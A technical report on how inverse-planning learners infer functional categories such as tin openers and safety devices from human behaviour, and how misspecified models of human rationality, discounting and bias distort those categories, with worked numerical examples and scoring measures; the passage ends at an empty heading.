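# How wrong models of human bias distort functional categories inferred from behaviour

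## Inferring what things are for from how people act

People group many objects by what they are for. These groups, such as tin openers, seats and safety devices, are called functional categories. Anyone who lacks such a category can try to learn it by watching what people do with objects and inferring the goals that would explain their behaviour. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have each developed formal methods for inferring goals this way. All of these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. The assumption is never quite right, because people are forgetful, short-sighted and set in their ways, and how badly this distorts the categories is an open question.

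Suppose an observer who has never seen a kitchen watches people open sealed tins and has to work out which objects are tin openers. One person clamps a hinged steel tool onto the rim and turns a key. Another works a short hooked blade around the lid. A third finds the drawer empty and drives a knife through the top. The next drawer holds a bottle opener that looks much like the hooked blade, but nobody with a tin ever reaches for it. If the observer went by resemblance, the hooked blade would be grouped with the bottle opener. It belongs with the steel tool because people fetch either one when they have a tin and want what is inside. To use this fact, the observer needs some view of how wanting leads to fetching.

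### Inverse planning

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals, beliefs or concepts by asking which of them would make the observed actions likely. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a woman, Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer who assumes that Alice weighs the food against the walk can conclude that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the truck was there. This inference depends largely on the trucks she passed, because a walk to the only truck would have shown little more than hunger. Similarly, in a house with no tin opener, stabbing the tin's lid with a knife is poor evidence that knives are for opening tins.

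The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a possible goal $g$ and an observed action $a$,

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, and $P(a \mid g)$ is how likely a person with that goal would be to act in that way. The denominator sums over all the goals being considered, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rule also works for unknowns other than goals. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, state it for any mixture of hidden mental variables, including what the person believes and has seen, and sum over the variables they aren't trying to infer. The unknown can also be a fact about an object, such as whether it opens tins, as long as the person knows that fact and acts on it.

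The term $P(a \mid g)$ has to come from somewhere, and its source is the human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce actions. Most human models share a few parts. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how much the person values taking action $a$ in situation $s$, before any planning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a benefit for each step of delay, so that the value of following a policy $\pi$ from situation $s$ onwards is

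$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where $E_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a benefit of 10 that arrives in five steps is worth about 5.9 now. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth about 0.3.

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Real people do not, and the usual allowance for this is to treat them as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Writing $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and planning well afterwards,

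$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. (*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same formula with costs instead of values, so its exponent has a minus sign.) A Boltzmann-rational person often makes small mistakes but rarely large ones.

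An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on $\beta$. Suppose an observer gives an unfamiliar tool a 20% chance of being a tin opener. Someone holding a tin can either pry at the lid with a spoon within reach, which is worth 1, or cross the room for the tool, which is worth 3 if it opens tins and −1 if it does not. The person knows what the tool does and crosses the room. If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$, the trip has probability 0.88 if the tool opens tins and 0.12 otherwise, and Bayes' rule raises the 20% to 65%. If the observer assumes $\beta = 0.25$, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the 20% rises only to 29%. An observer who counts an object as a tin opener once the probability passes one half would therefore include the tool with $\beta = 1$ but not with $\beta = 0.25$, after watching the same action.

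In machine learning, inverse planning that recovers a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Economists explain the randomness differently, though. In their models, a person always picks the best action, and the choice looks random only because an observer cannot see everything the person is weighing up. The methods work at scale. Google researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust also stress that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, however much data there is. In the extreme case, if people just take a best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything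 they do, because it makes every action equally good.

### Three senses of "for"

"What it is for" can mean at least three things. A dinner plate's intended function is to hold food, because that is what its maker meant it to do. If a household keeps the plate under a potted plant, that is its current function there. The plate also has the capacity to serve as a weight for pressing water out of tofu, whether or not anyone in the house has thought of it. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, which groups the plant and tofu uses under the philosopher Beth Preston's term "system functions". It makes sense to separate these two uses here, because a learner that relies on behaviour can watch what people do with a plate but has to guess what they could do with it.

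Philosophers disagree about what fixes the intended function. Karen Neander thinks it is enough that somebody selects the object in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. A shoe then acquires the function of a hammer the moment its owner decides to knock in a nail with the heel, which makes it hard to distinguish intended function from improvised use. Ruth Millikan appeals to history instead. A standard can opener is for opening cans because people kept copying earlier ones that did so, and it keeps that function even when it is too damaged to work. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from the plan for using the object that its designer passes on to users, and require some justification for thinking the plan will work. These disputes matter for scoring a learner, because if the observer in the kitchen classifies the knife as a tin opener, they are wrong about what its maker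 intended but right about how one household opens its tins.

On any of these readings, a functional category cannot be recognised from the shape or material of its members. Money, another of the encyclopedia's examples, includes both gold ingots and bitcoin. Xie, Shu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction*, list chairs, tables, benches and grass as things that meet the need for rest in a public square, while a vending machine belongs under both hunger and thirst. People avoid a freshly painted bench that would otherwise attract them. The system in the paper is an early example of an observer like the one in the kitchen. It used surveillance video too coarse to show what the objects were, and assumed that people know the layout, head for one destination at a time and take the shortest walkable path to it. It then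 searched for the arrangement of attracting objects that made the recorded paths most probable, and grouped the objects into functional classes by how people moved around them. Its human model makes a path exponentially less probable as the energy it takes increases, which is the Boltzmann formula with energy in place of value.

People can also infer an object's function when its appearance doesn't reveal it. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 participants to place identical-looking keys on trays in small grid-like rooms to help a newcomer who did not know which key opened which door. Fifty other participants then judged which door each key opened. In one room the key was about equally far from two doors, so distance alone would have suggested even odds, but participants gave one door a probability of roughly 90%, probably because they considered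 why a helpful person would have chosen that tray. Across all the rooms, a model that reasons this way had a correlation of 0.949 with these judgements, compared with 0.906 for a model that uses only distance. The gain is modest, and the helpers were deliberately giving hints, unlike people who are opening tins for their own supper.

### Wrong models of people

A human model is misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name the three most common models in the field: that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational, and that they maximise "causal entropy", a relative of Boltzmann-rationality that keeps behaviour as varied as the goal allows. The relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complicated than any of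 these models, so all three are misspecified for human data.

Some ways of being wrong are worse than others. A learner may only misjudge how noisy people are, which amounts to picking the wrong $\beta$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) separates this from systematic biases, which push behaviour in the same direction again and again. Random slips tend to cancel out as observations accumulate. A bias does not, and a learner that takes it for a preference can grow more confident in the wrong answer with every further tin. Five such errors matter most for functional categories:

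- Myopia: people give too little weight to benefits that come late, so they neglect things like smoke alarms, and a learner that credits them with foresight concludes that smoke alarms are worth little.
- Inconsistent goals: the same person locks the biscuits away in the morning and hunts for the key at night, and no single fixed reward makes sense of both.
- Habit: people go on reaching for the old tool after a better one has arrived, so how often they use a thing is a poor guide to how well it serves them.
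- Misuse: people put an object to work at something it does badly or that its maker never meant, by mistake or for want of anything better.
- Unnoticed functions: people leave a feature alone because they do not know it exists, and the learner takes their inaction as evidence that the feature has no use.

### Natural concepts and human purposes

The worry about categories comes from a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. The second, human-compatibility, is that these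 summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two as empirical and the third as more of a mathematical claim, to be settled at least partly by theorems. *Natural Latents (2025)* supplies some of that mathematics by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that one agent's concepts will translate into another's.

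Wentworth was interested in artificial intelligence. Human values are about things like trees, cars and other people, and a machine without those concepts could hardly act on those values. Functional categories are hard for this programme because they depend on human purposes. The gear's angle affects the gearbox regardless of who observes it, but an object counts as a tin opener only because people want to eat what is in tins. To learn such categories, a machine must first infer people's purposes correctly, and it does so using a model of human behaviour.

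Readers made a similar point in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One found the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on the quirks of human social instincts. Another brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who pictured a voyage so differently from a modern chart that anthropologists struggled to understand them. Wentworth answered that needs and values only determine which concepts a mind uses from a discrete set, and that the set itself does not depend on values. He concluded that one can define human concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values. If this holds for tin openers, a wrong model of humans should distort the inferred category only to a limited extent.

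Another remark in the same exchange supports this point. A concept that would otherwise be unnatural can become natural once influential agents start to use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. For example, shops and kitchen drawers keep tin openers apart from corkscrews, so an observer might learn the category from the shelves without seeing a tin opened. But people with their own goals and habits stocked those shelves, so inferring a purpose from the arrangement still requires some kind of model of humans.

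Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of giving a category learner the same behaviour with several different human models and scoring the categories it infers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns rewards. Skalse and Abate's analysis suggests that very mild misspecification of the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. In the simulations in *Human irrationality (2021)*, wrongly assuming that people were Boltzmann-rational hurt reward inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. It is unclear how far these results apply to categories, because an object's inferred value can be badly wrong and still place the object on the correct side of the category boundary.

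Work on inferred concepts is scarcer. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, with a learner that infers a person's concepts and values together. It shows that neglecting the concepts leads to systematic errors about the values, whereas this report considers the same dependence in the other direction. Psychological studies of artifacts add evidence on how people decide what a thing is for. The remaining gaps can be addressed only with small worked calculations like the one with the spoon, which can show that an error is possible but not how often it happens.

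## How to build and score a learner of functional categories

To measure how a wrong human model distorts categories, a researcher needs a learner that produces categories and a way to mark its answers. Building and scoring one takes five steps:

1. Choose the objects, the purposes and the choices to observe.
2. Choose a human model.
3. Infer how much each object is worth to people for each purpose.
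4. Turn these values into categories.
5. Score the categories against an answer key.

The human model comes in at step 2, and every later step depends on it. An invented example with one purpose and two tools illustrates the procedure. In one kitchen, people open tins with an opener 88% of the time and with a knife 12% of the time.

### Objects, purposes and choices

A useful observation records what the person wanted to do, which object they took and which others they could have taken. Without a record of the alternatives, someone who used a knife because they had no opener would seem to prefer the knife. In the example, both tools are always in the drawer and take equal effort to fetch.

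The researcher also needs an answer key. In a simulation this is easy, because the researcher sets the true value of every object for every purpose, and the true categories follow from those values. With real people, the key has to come from something other than the behaviour the learner is trained on, such as a test of how well each tool opens tins. The key also has to use one sense of what an object is "for", such as its current function, so that the same answer cannot be both right and wrong.

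### Choosing the human model

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a model of a human as a planner, a function that takes a situation and some parameters and returns behaviour. The parameters can include what the person values, how steeply they discount the future and what they wrongly believe. Before inferring parameters from behaviour, the researcher decides which to fix and which to learn. The researcher has to fix some, because behaviour alone supports no useful conclusion about what a person values.

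In the kitchen example, the Boltzmann formula makes the 88% depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value between the tools, which must be about 1.99. A $\beta$ of 1 with a difference of 1.99 fits exactly as well as a $\beta$ of 0.5 with a difference of 3.98. If the researcher allows negative values of $\beta$, the knife could even be the better tool, with people reliably picking the worse one. Watching people open more tins would not distinguish between these explanations. The usual solution is to fix $\beta$, here at 1, and learn the values.

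Boltzmann-rationality is the standard choice of model but sometimes a poor one. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled people as planners who look a limited distance ahead, carry out part of a plan and then plan again. They tested this model on a maze game in which a player needs keys to reach one of three gems. In one recording, the player sets off, realises a second key is needed and turns back for it. Under the limited-planning model, the turn counted as evidence about which gem the player wanted. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for people undoing their last move by chance, so it kept assigning a higher probability to the wrong gem. Over ten recordings, the limited-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann-rational model.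 There were only eight observers, but the gap is large.

More elaborate models can include the person's false beliefs or their construal, the simplified picture of a task that they use to plan. Zhang and colleagues had a language model propose which mental variables to include. Their system scores each candidate model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for each extra variable. Automating the choice saves a lot of manual work, but certainty is a risky criterion because a learner that mistakes a bias for a preference can be both certain and wrong.

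### From choices to values

With the human model fixed, the learner looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write it as

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown values, $a_t$ is the choice that the person made in situation $s_t$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the human model's probability for that choice. For the two tools, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

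$$P(\text{opener}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(v_{\text{opener}} - v_{\text{knife}}))}$$

The best fit makes this probability equal to the observed 88%. Solving for the difference in value with $\beta = 1$ gives

$$v_{\text{opener}} - v_{\text{knife}} = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.99$$

Choices show only the difference in value between the tools. If both tools were worth 5 more, people would choose between them as before. To give a tool a value of its own, the researcher has to pick a zero point, such as the value of using the knife or of leaving the tin shut.

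The figure becomes more precise with more tins. If the 88% came from 25 tins (22 with the opener and 3 with the knife), a rough 95% range for the difference is 0.8 to 3.2. With 2,500 tins, the range is 1.87 to 2.11. Both ranges account only for sampling error and assume that the human model is right, so a wrong $\beta$ could put the true difference far outside both.

### The membership rule

An object belongs to a functional category when its inferred value for the category's purpose exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed number or the value of a rival object. In the kitchen example, the opener's value is 1.99 higher than that of its rival, the knife, so the opener counts as the tin-opening tool. When there are several purposes, an object can belong to several categories or to none.

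The distance between an object's inferred value and the threshold is its margin, which is 1.99 for the opener. A wrong human model changes the category only if it moves an object's value toward the threshold by more than the margin. The kind of threshold matters too. If the threshold is the knife's value, the opener is in the category for any positive $\beta$, because $\beta$ changes the size of the difference between them but not its sign. If the rule instead required an object to be worth at least 1.5 more than the knife, a learner that assumed $\beta = 2$ would infer a difference of 1.00 and leave the opener out.

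A learner that keeps track of its uncertainty also needs a probability cutoff for counting an object as a member. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, point out that this cutoff should depend on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If leaving out a true member incurs a loss of $a_1$ and including a false one incurs a loss of $a_2$, the learner should include an object when its probability of membership exceeds $a_2/(a_1+a_2)$. Equal losses give a cutoff of 50%. If overlooking a safety device is nine times as bad as wrongly including something, the cutoff falls to 10%. With 25 tins and a threshold of 1.5, the opener has about a 79% chance of being above the threshold. The learner would therefore include it if the losses were equal, but not if a false inclusion were four times as bad as an omission, which raises the cutoff to 80%.

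### Grouping afterwards or at the same time

The kitchen learner works in stages: it infers values and then sorts the objects. A joint learner instead gives each object a hidden category label and infers labels and values together. Writing $z$ for the labels, $v$ for the values and $D$ for the observed choices, it uses

$$P(z, v \mid D) \propto P(D \mid v)\,P(v \mid z)\,P(z)$$

The term $P(D \mid v)$ is the human model. The term $P(v \mid z)$ expresses the assumption that objects in the same category have similar values for the purpose, and $P(z)$ is the prior probability of the grouping.

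A joint learner is useful mainly because it can apply what it has learned about common objects to rare ones. Suppose people choose a third tool over the knife in two cases out of three. Those choices alone suggest a difference in value of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which would fail a threshold of 1. But suppose the learner also has data on many other tools, which fall into two equally common groups, good openers worth about 2 more than the knife and useless ones worth about 2 less. Two choices out of three are then over seven times as likely from a good opener as from a useless one. The joint learner gives the tool an 88% chance of being a good opener and raises its expected value to about 1.5 more than the knife's, so it passes. These numbers are again invented, but rarely used objects are common in any real house.

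Several existing systems infer groups and rewards together, though they group demonstrations rather than objects. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method by Babes and colleagues that alternates between estimating which reward lies behind each demonstration and refitting each reward to the demonstrations assigned to it. Other researchers have used the approach to sort students by how they behave in a course. Most of these methods can handle only situations described by a modest number of discrete features, 17 in the case of the students. To use them for functional categories, a researcher would have to attach the hidden group labels to tools and devices instead of demonstrations.

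A learner that works in stages is easier to program, and the researcher can replace the human model without changing the grouping step. The drawback is overconfidence. Lipman and Rodriguez studied a similar two-stage problem in political science. Political scientists infer legislators' preferences from their votes, then use those estimates to test theories about the legislators' behaviour. They usually treat the estimates as known facts, so the second stage understates the uncertainty of its conclusions. Similarly, a staged learner might list the opener as a member without showing that it had a 21% chance of falling below the line.

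A compromise called cut inference fixes this. The learner draws many plausible sets of values from the first stage, sorts the objects once for each set, and reports how often each object lands in each category. It would classify the opener as a member in about 79% of the draws. Information about the categories never changes the values.

Joint inference is the best option when every part of a model is right, but one wrong part can distort the others in unpredictable ways. Statisticians developed cut inference to address this problem. In an example from *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017), the model of how the body processes a drug is more trustworthy than the model of what the drug does to the body, so researchers sometimes fit the first model alone to keep the second from distorting it. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) finds that this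 precaution helps when the doubtful part is grossly wrong and makes little difference when the error is mild.

Functional categories reverse this situation because the doubtful part, the human model, comes first. Cutting the feedback protects the values from a bad assumption about categories, but it doesn't protect the categories from a bad human model. A joint learner might do better or worse. If people use one tool far more than its value warrants, similar tools in the same category could bring its inferred value back down. But the overused tool could also raise the inferred values of the whole category, putting a few poor tools over the threshold. The staged design is easier to interpret in an experiment on human models, because an error in the human model can affect the categories only through the values.

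### When the number of categories is unknown

So far the purposes have been known in advance, which also fixes the number of categories. A more ambitious learner would infer how many kinds of tool there are. The method in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) does this for demonstrations, inferring the number of different reward functions as well as the functions themselves.

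They rely on a Dirichlet process, a way of assigning a prior probability to every possible grouping without limiting the number of groups. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, give the formula. For $N$ objects in $k$ groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$,

$$P(z) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+N)}\,\alpha^{k}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma(n_j)$$

where $\Gamma(n)$ is $(n-1)!$ for whole numbers and a larger $\alpha$ favours more groups. With three objects and $\alpha = 1$, there is a one-third chance that all three belong together and a one-sixth chance that all are separate. Each of the three ways of pairing two and leaving one out also has a one-sixth chance.

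With this freedom, six objects can form 203 different groupings and twenty can form about 52 trillion, so the learner has to sample groupings instead of checking them all. It then has to summarise many plausible groupings as one. Reporting the most probable grouping is a poor solution, because it treats a grouping with one misplaced object as no better than one with every object misplaced. Wade and Ghahramani recommend choosing the grouping with the smallest expected error, measured by the variation of information (explained below). A learner that chooses its answer this way has a slight advantage if the researcher scores it with the same measure.

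Somebody also has to look at the members of each group and name the purpose they share, because nothing in the formula connects a group to, say, opening tins. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that the inferred number of groups keeps growing with the data when the assumed form of each group is even slightly wrong. A first experiment on human models would do better to fix the purposes in advance.

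### Scoring the categories

Suppose a drawer holds three tin openers (a hinged one, a hooked blade and an electric one) and three cutting tools (a bread knife, a paring knife and scissors). The learner groups them correctly, except that it puts the paring knife with the tin openers. There are at least three ways to score this mistake.

The simplest is the share of objects that would need a new label. Bourel, Ghattas and González (2019), in *Comparing partitions through the Matching Error*, define it as

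$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\max_\sigma \sum_i n_{i\sigma(i)}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of objects in both true group $i$ and inferred group $j$, and $\sigma$ is the pairing of true and inferred groups that matches the most objects. Five of the six objects are in matching groups, so the error is 1/6, or about 17%.

The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of objects. It asks how often the two groupings agree that a pair belongs together, and corrects for agreement by chance. A perfect match has a score of 1, and random grouping has an average score of 0. In the form that Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give,

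$$AR = \frac{2(NT - PQ)}{N(P+Q) - 2PQ}$$

where $N$ is the total number of pairs, $P$ and $Q$ are the numbers of pairs that the true and the inferred grouping put together, and $T$ is the number that both put together. The drawer has 15 pairs. The true grouping joins 6 of them, the inferred grouping joins 7, and 4 appear in both. The index is therefore 36/111, or about 0.32. This seems harsh for one misplaced knife, but in such a small drawer the knife affects a third of all pairs.

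The variation of information treats each grouping as a message about where an object belongs, and measures how much the two messages differ. If $H(z)$ and $H(\hat z)$ are the entropies of the true and inferred groupings, meaning the average number of bits needed to say which group an object is in, and $H(z,\hat z)$ is the entropy of the two together, then

$$VI = 2H(z,\hat z) - H(z) - H(\hat z)$$

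Identical groupings score 0. In the drawer, the true groups are equal in size, so their entropy $H(z)$ is 1 bit. The inferred groups of four and two have an entropy of 0.92 bits. Together the two groupings sort the objects into sets of three, one and two, with a joint entropy of 1.46 bits. The variation of information is therefore 2 × 1.46 − 1 − 0.92, or 1 bit. The maximum for six objects is 2.58 bits.

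All three measures can miss the loss of a small category. For example, suppose a house has ten cooking tools, eight cleaning tools and two safety devices (a smoke alarm and a fire blanket). If the learner puts the smoke alarm with the cleaning tools and the fire blanket with the cooking tools, the safety category disappears.

| Measure | Perfect score | Six objects, one misplaced | Twenty objects, safety category lost |
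|---|---|---|---|
| Share relabelled | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Variation of information (bits) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The second result scores better than the first on every measure, even though the learner has lost a whole category, perhaps the most important one. Warrens and van der Hoef show that this happens with the adjusted Rand index because each group's influence grows roughly with the square of its size. As a remedy, they propose calculating the fraction of each true category's pairs that the learner kept together. For the house, this is 100% for cooking and cleaning and 0% for safety.

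The choice of measure also matters more when groups differ in size. Bourel and colleagues simulated pairs of related groupings of 1,000 objects and compared the matching error with the unadjusted Rand index. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.99 with groups of equal size and −0.83 with unequal groups. The correlations are negative because the matching error measures error and the Rand index measures agreement.

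Another problem is that these measures don't depend on what the groups are called. If a learner put every tin opener under "not for opening tins" and everything else under "for opening tins", all three would give it a perfect score. The measures suit a learner that invents its own groups. When the purposes have names, as in the kitchen, the researcher should keep the labels fixed and count the objects wrongly included in or left out of each category. This also works for objects that belong to several categories, because each purpose has its own count.

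### A fair comparison with rewards

To find out whether a wrong human model distorts categories more or less than rewards, the researcher has to infer both from the same fit, so that the choices, the human model and its error are the same for each.

Researchers keep the data fixed less often than one might expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their learner with a wrong human model by changing the simulated people and leaving the learner unchanged. In a maze game, it identified the right goal 73% of the time when the people planned as modelled, and 90% of the time when they planned with a better sense of distance. In a game of stacking lettered blocks, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when they planned more crudely. Accuracy rose in the maze despite the wrong model because better planners leave clearer evidence, which outweighed the mismatch. To separate the effect of the wrong model from that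 of the changed behaviour, the researcher should hold the behaviour constant and vary the model, as Hong and colleagues did in part of their work. They built an imitation of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, then moved the learner's human model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

The next requirement is a measure of how wrong the human model is. Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, which in a given situation is

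$$D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the human model matches actual behaviour, and grows as the model gives less probability to what people really do. If the opener is worth 1.99 more than the knife, and the model wrongly assumes $\beta = 0.5$, it predicts that people will use the opener 73% of the time instead of the actual 88%, a divergence of about 0.07. Assuming $\beta = 2$ gives a prediction of 98% and a divergence of about 0.13, so doubling $\beta$ is a bigger error than halving it. A model of perfectly rational people would rule out the knife, and its divergence would be infinite. Hong and colleagues put the actual behaviour first in the formula because the data come from it, and because a usable model has to allow for everything people do.

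The researcher must calculate the divergence using the true values, before any fitting. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ can reproduce the 88% by inferring a difference of 3.98, so after fitting the divergence would be zero even though the inferred difference would be twice the true one. This is a strong reason to begin with simulated people, whose true values the researcher knows.

A score can use either the human model's worst divergence over all situations and all possible rewards, or its average divergence over the situations people actually meet. The average is usually suitable but can hide the errors that matter for a small category. If 1% of choices concern safety, and the human model has a divergence of 0.5 there and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.005. It would be sensible to report the divergence for each purpose separately.

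A model that predicts behaviour badly may still support good inferences. In the key-and-door experiment by Ying and colleagues, a model using only distance predicted newcomers' judgements almost as well as the fuller model did, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with where people had put the keys. Newcomers' judgements can be wrong, and the two results come from different tasks, but they are a reason to measure error in the human model separately from error in the conclusion.

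The last requirement is a common scale for the results. Errors in rewards and errors in categories have different units, so a squared error of 0.4 can't be compared directly with 17% of objects relabelled. One solution is to have a helper act on each result and measure how much the person loses. Suppose that an opener is worth 2 to the person, a hooked blade 1.5 and a knife 0, and that anything above 1 counts as a tin opener. A helper who knows the values fetches the opener, and the person loses nothing. A helper who knows only the category picks the opener or the blade at random, and the person loses 0.25 on average. This loss occurs even when the human model is correct, because the category leaves out the difference in value between the two objects. The fair comparison is therefore how much the loss with each helper rises when the human model is wrong.

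Which helper loses more depends on the error. If a wrong model puts the opener at 1.4 and the blade at 1.6, the first helper fetches the blade and loses 0.5. The category is unchanged, so the second helper's average loss stays at 0.25. If the model instead gets the opener and the blade right but puts the knife at 1.1, the first helper still fetches the opener. The second now has a one-in-three chance of bringing the knife, and its average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.83.

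Hong and colleagues chose not to judge rewards by the loss from acting on them. In some environments tiny errors in the reward cause large losses, so no guarantee is possible without knowing where the learner will act. This is less of a problem for a comparison if the researcher fixes the helper's tasks in advance and uses the same ones for both results. The researcher also has to fix the thresholds in advance and include objects at a range of distances from them, because the categories would stay the same under almost any human model if every tool were either excellent or useless, and hardly any would if every tool were close to a threshold.

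## Myopia and inconsistent goals

The error from unmodelled myopia can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintaining a smoke alarm costs 1 now and brings a benefit of 10 after five steps. A person with a discount factor of 0.6 values that benefit today at 10 × 0.6⁵, or 0.78. This is less than the cost, so they let the battery run out.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 cannot attribute the flat battery to impatience. At that discount factor, any benefit above 1.3 would have justified the cost, so the learner infers that the benefit is below 1.3 and drops the alarm from the safety devices. The same person does maintain the front-door lock. It has the same cost of 1 and benefit of 10, but the benefit arrives after only one step, so it is worth 6 to them today. The learner therefore keeps the lock in the category.

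### How delay splits a category

A learner that records how often people maintain each device can infer a number instead of a limit. If $b$ is the benefit, $d$ the delay and $\gamma$ the person's discount factor, then under the Boltzmann formula (with $\beta$ and the cost known) the frequency of maintenance reveals the discounted benefit, $b\gamma^d$. The learner undoes the discounting with its own assumed factor, $\tilde\gamma$, and gets

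$$\hat b = b\left(\frac{\gamma}{\tilde\gamma}\right)^d$$

The table applies this to five devices that each bring a benefit of 10, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\tilde\gamma = 0.95$. A device counts as a member if its inferred benefit is at least 3.

| Delay in steps | Value to the person today | Inferred benefit | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.16 | 2.5 | No |
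| 4 | 1.30 | 1.6 | No |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.0 | No |

The learner has split one category in two according to delay, which is unrelated to what the devices are for.

All five devices have a true margin of 7, which protects them from milder errors. The smoke alarm stays in the category as long as the learner assumes a discount factor of no more than 0.76. At 0.7, for example, its inferred benefit is 4.6, less than half the true figure but still enough to keep it in the category. But the error compounds with every step of delay, so a long enough delay will eliminate any margin.

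The opposite mistake adds objects that do not belong in the category. Suppose the person is patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the learner assumes 0.6. The person repaints a warning sign on the gate, which costs 1 and brings a benefit of only 2 after five steps. That benefit is worth 1.55 to them today, more than the cost. Someone with a discount factor of 0.6 would repaint the sign only for a much larger benefit, so the learner infers a benefit of 19.9. For the lock, which has a true benefit of 10 after one step, it infers 15.8. The learner therefore includes a minor precaution in the category and ranks it above the lock.

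The learner can't detect either mistake from the behaviour, because it can fit the choices perfectly by adjusting the benefits. To infer the discount factor as well, it needs a further assumption. If it knew that the lock and the alarm were equally beneficial, it could infer the discount factor from how much the person values each device. Those values are 0.78 and 6, and their ratio, 0.13, is 0.6 to the fourth power. But the learner doesn't know whether the benefits are equal, because they are part of what it is trying to infer. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known in advance. They also cite two alternatives, which are to restrict what the rewards can be or to use data on several experts who plan over different horizons.

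A single discount factor, even a well-estimated one, may not describe a person accurately. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same person. If someone's factor is 0.7 in some weeks and 0.5 in others, the smoke alarm is worth 1.68 to them in the patient weeks and 0.31 in the impatient ones, so they would test it only in the patient weeks. A learner that assumed a constant factor of 0.6 would have to treat those tests as mistakes.

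### Temptation

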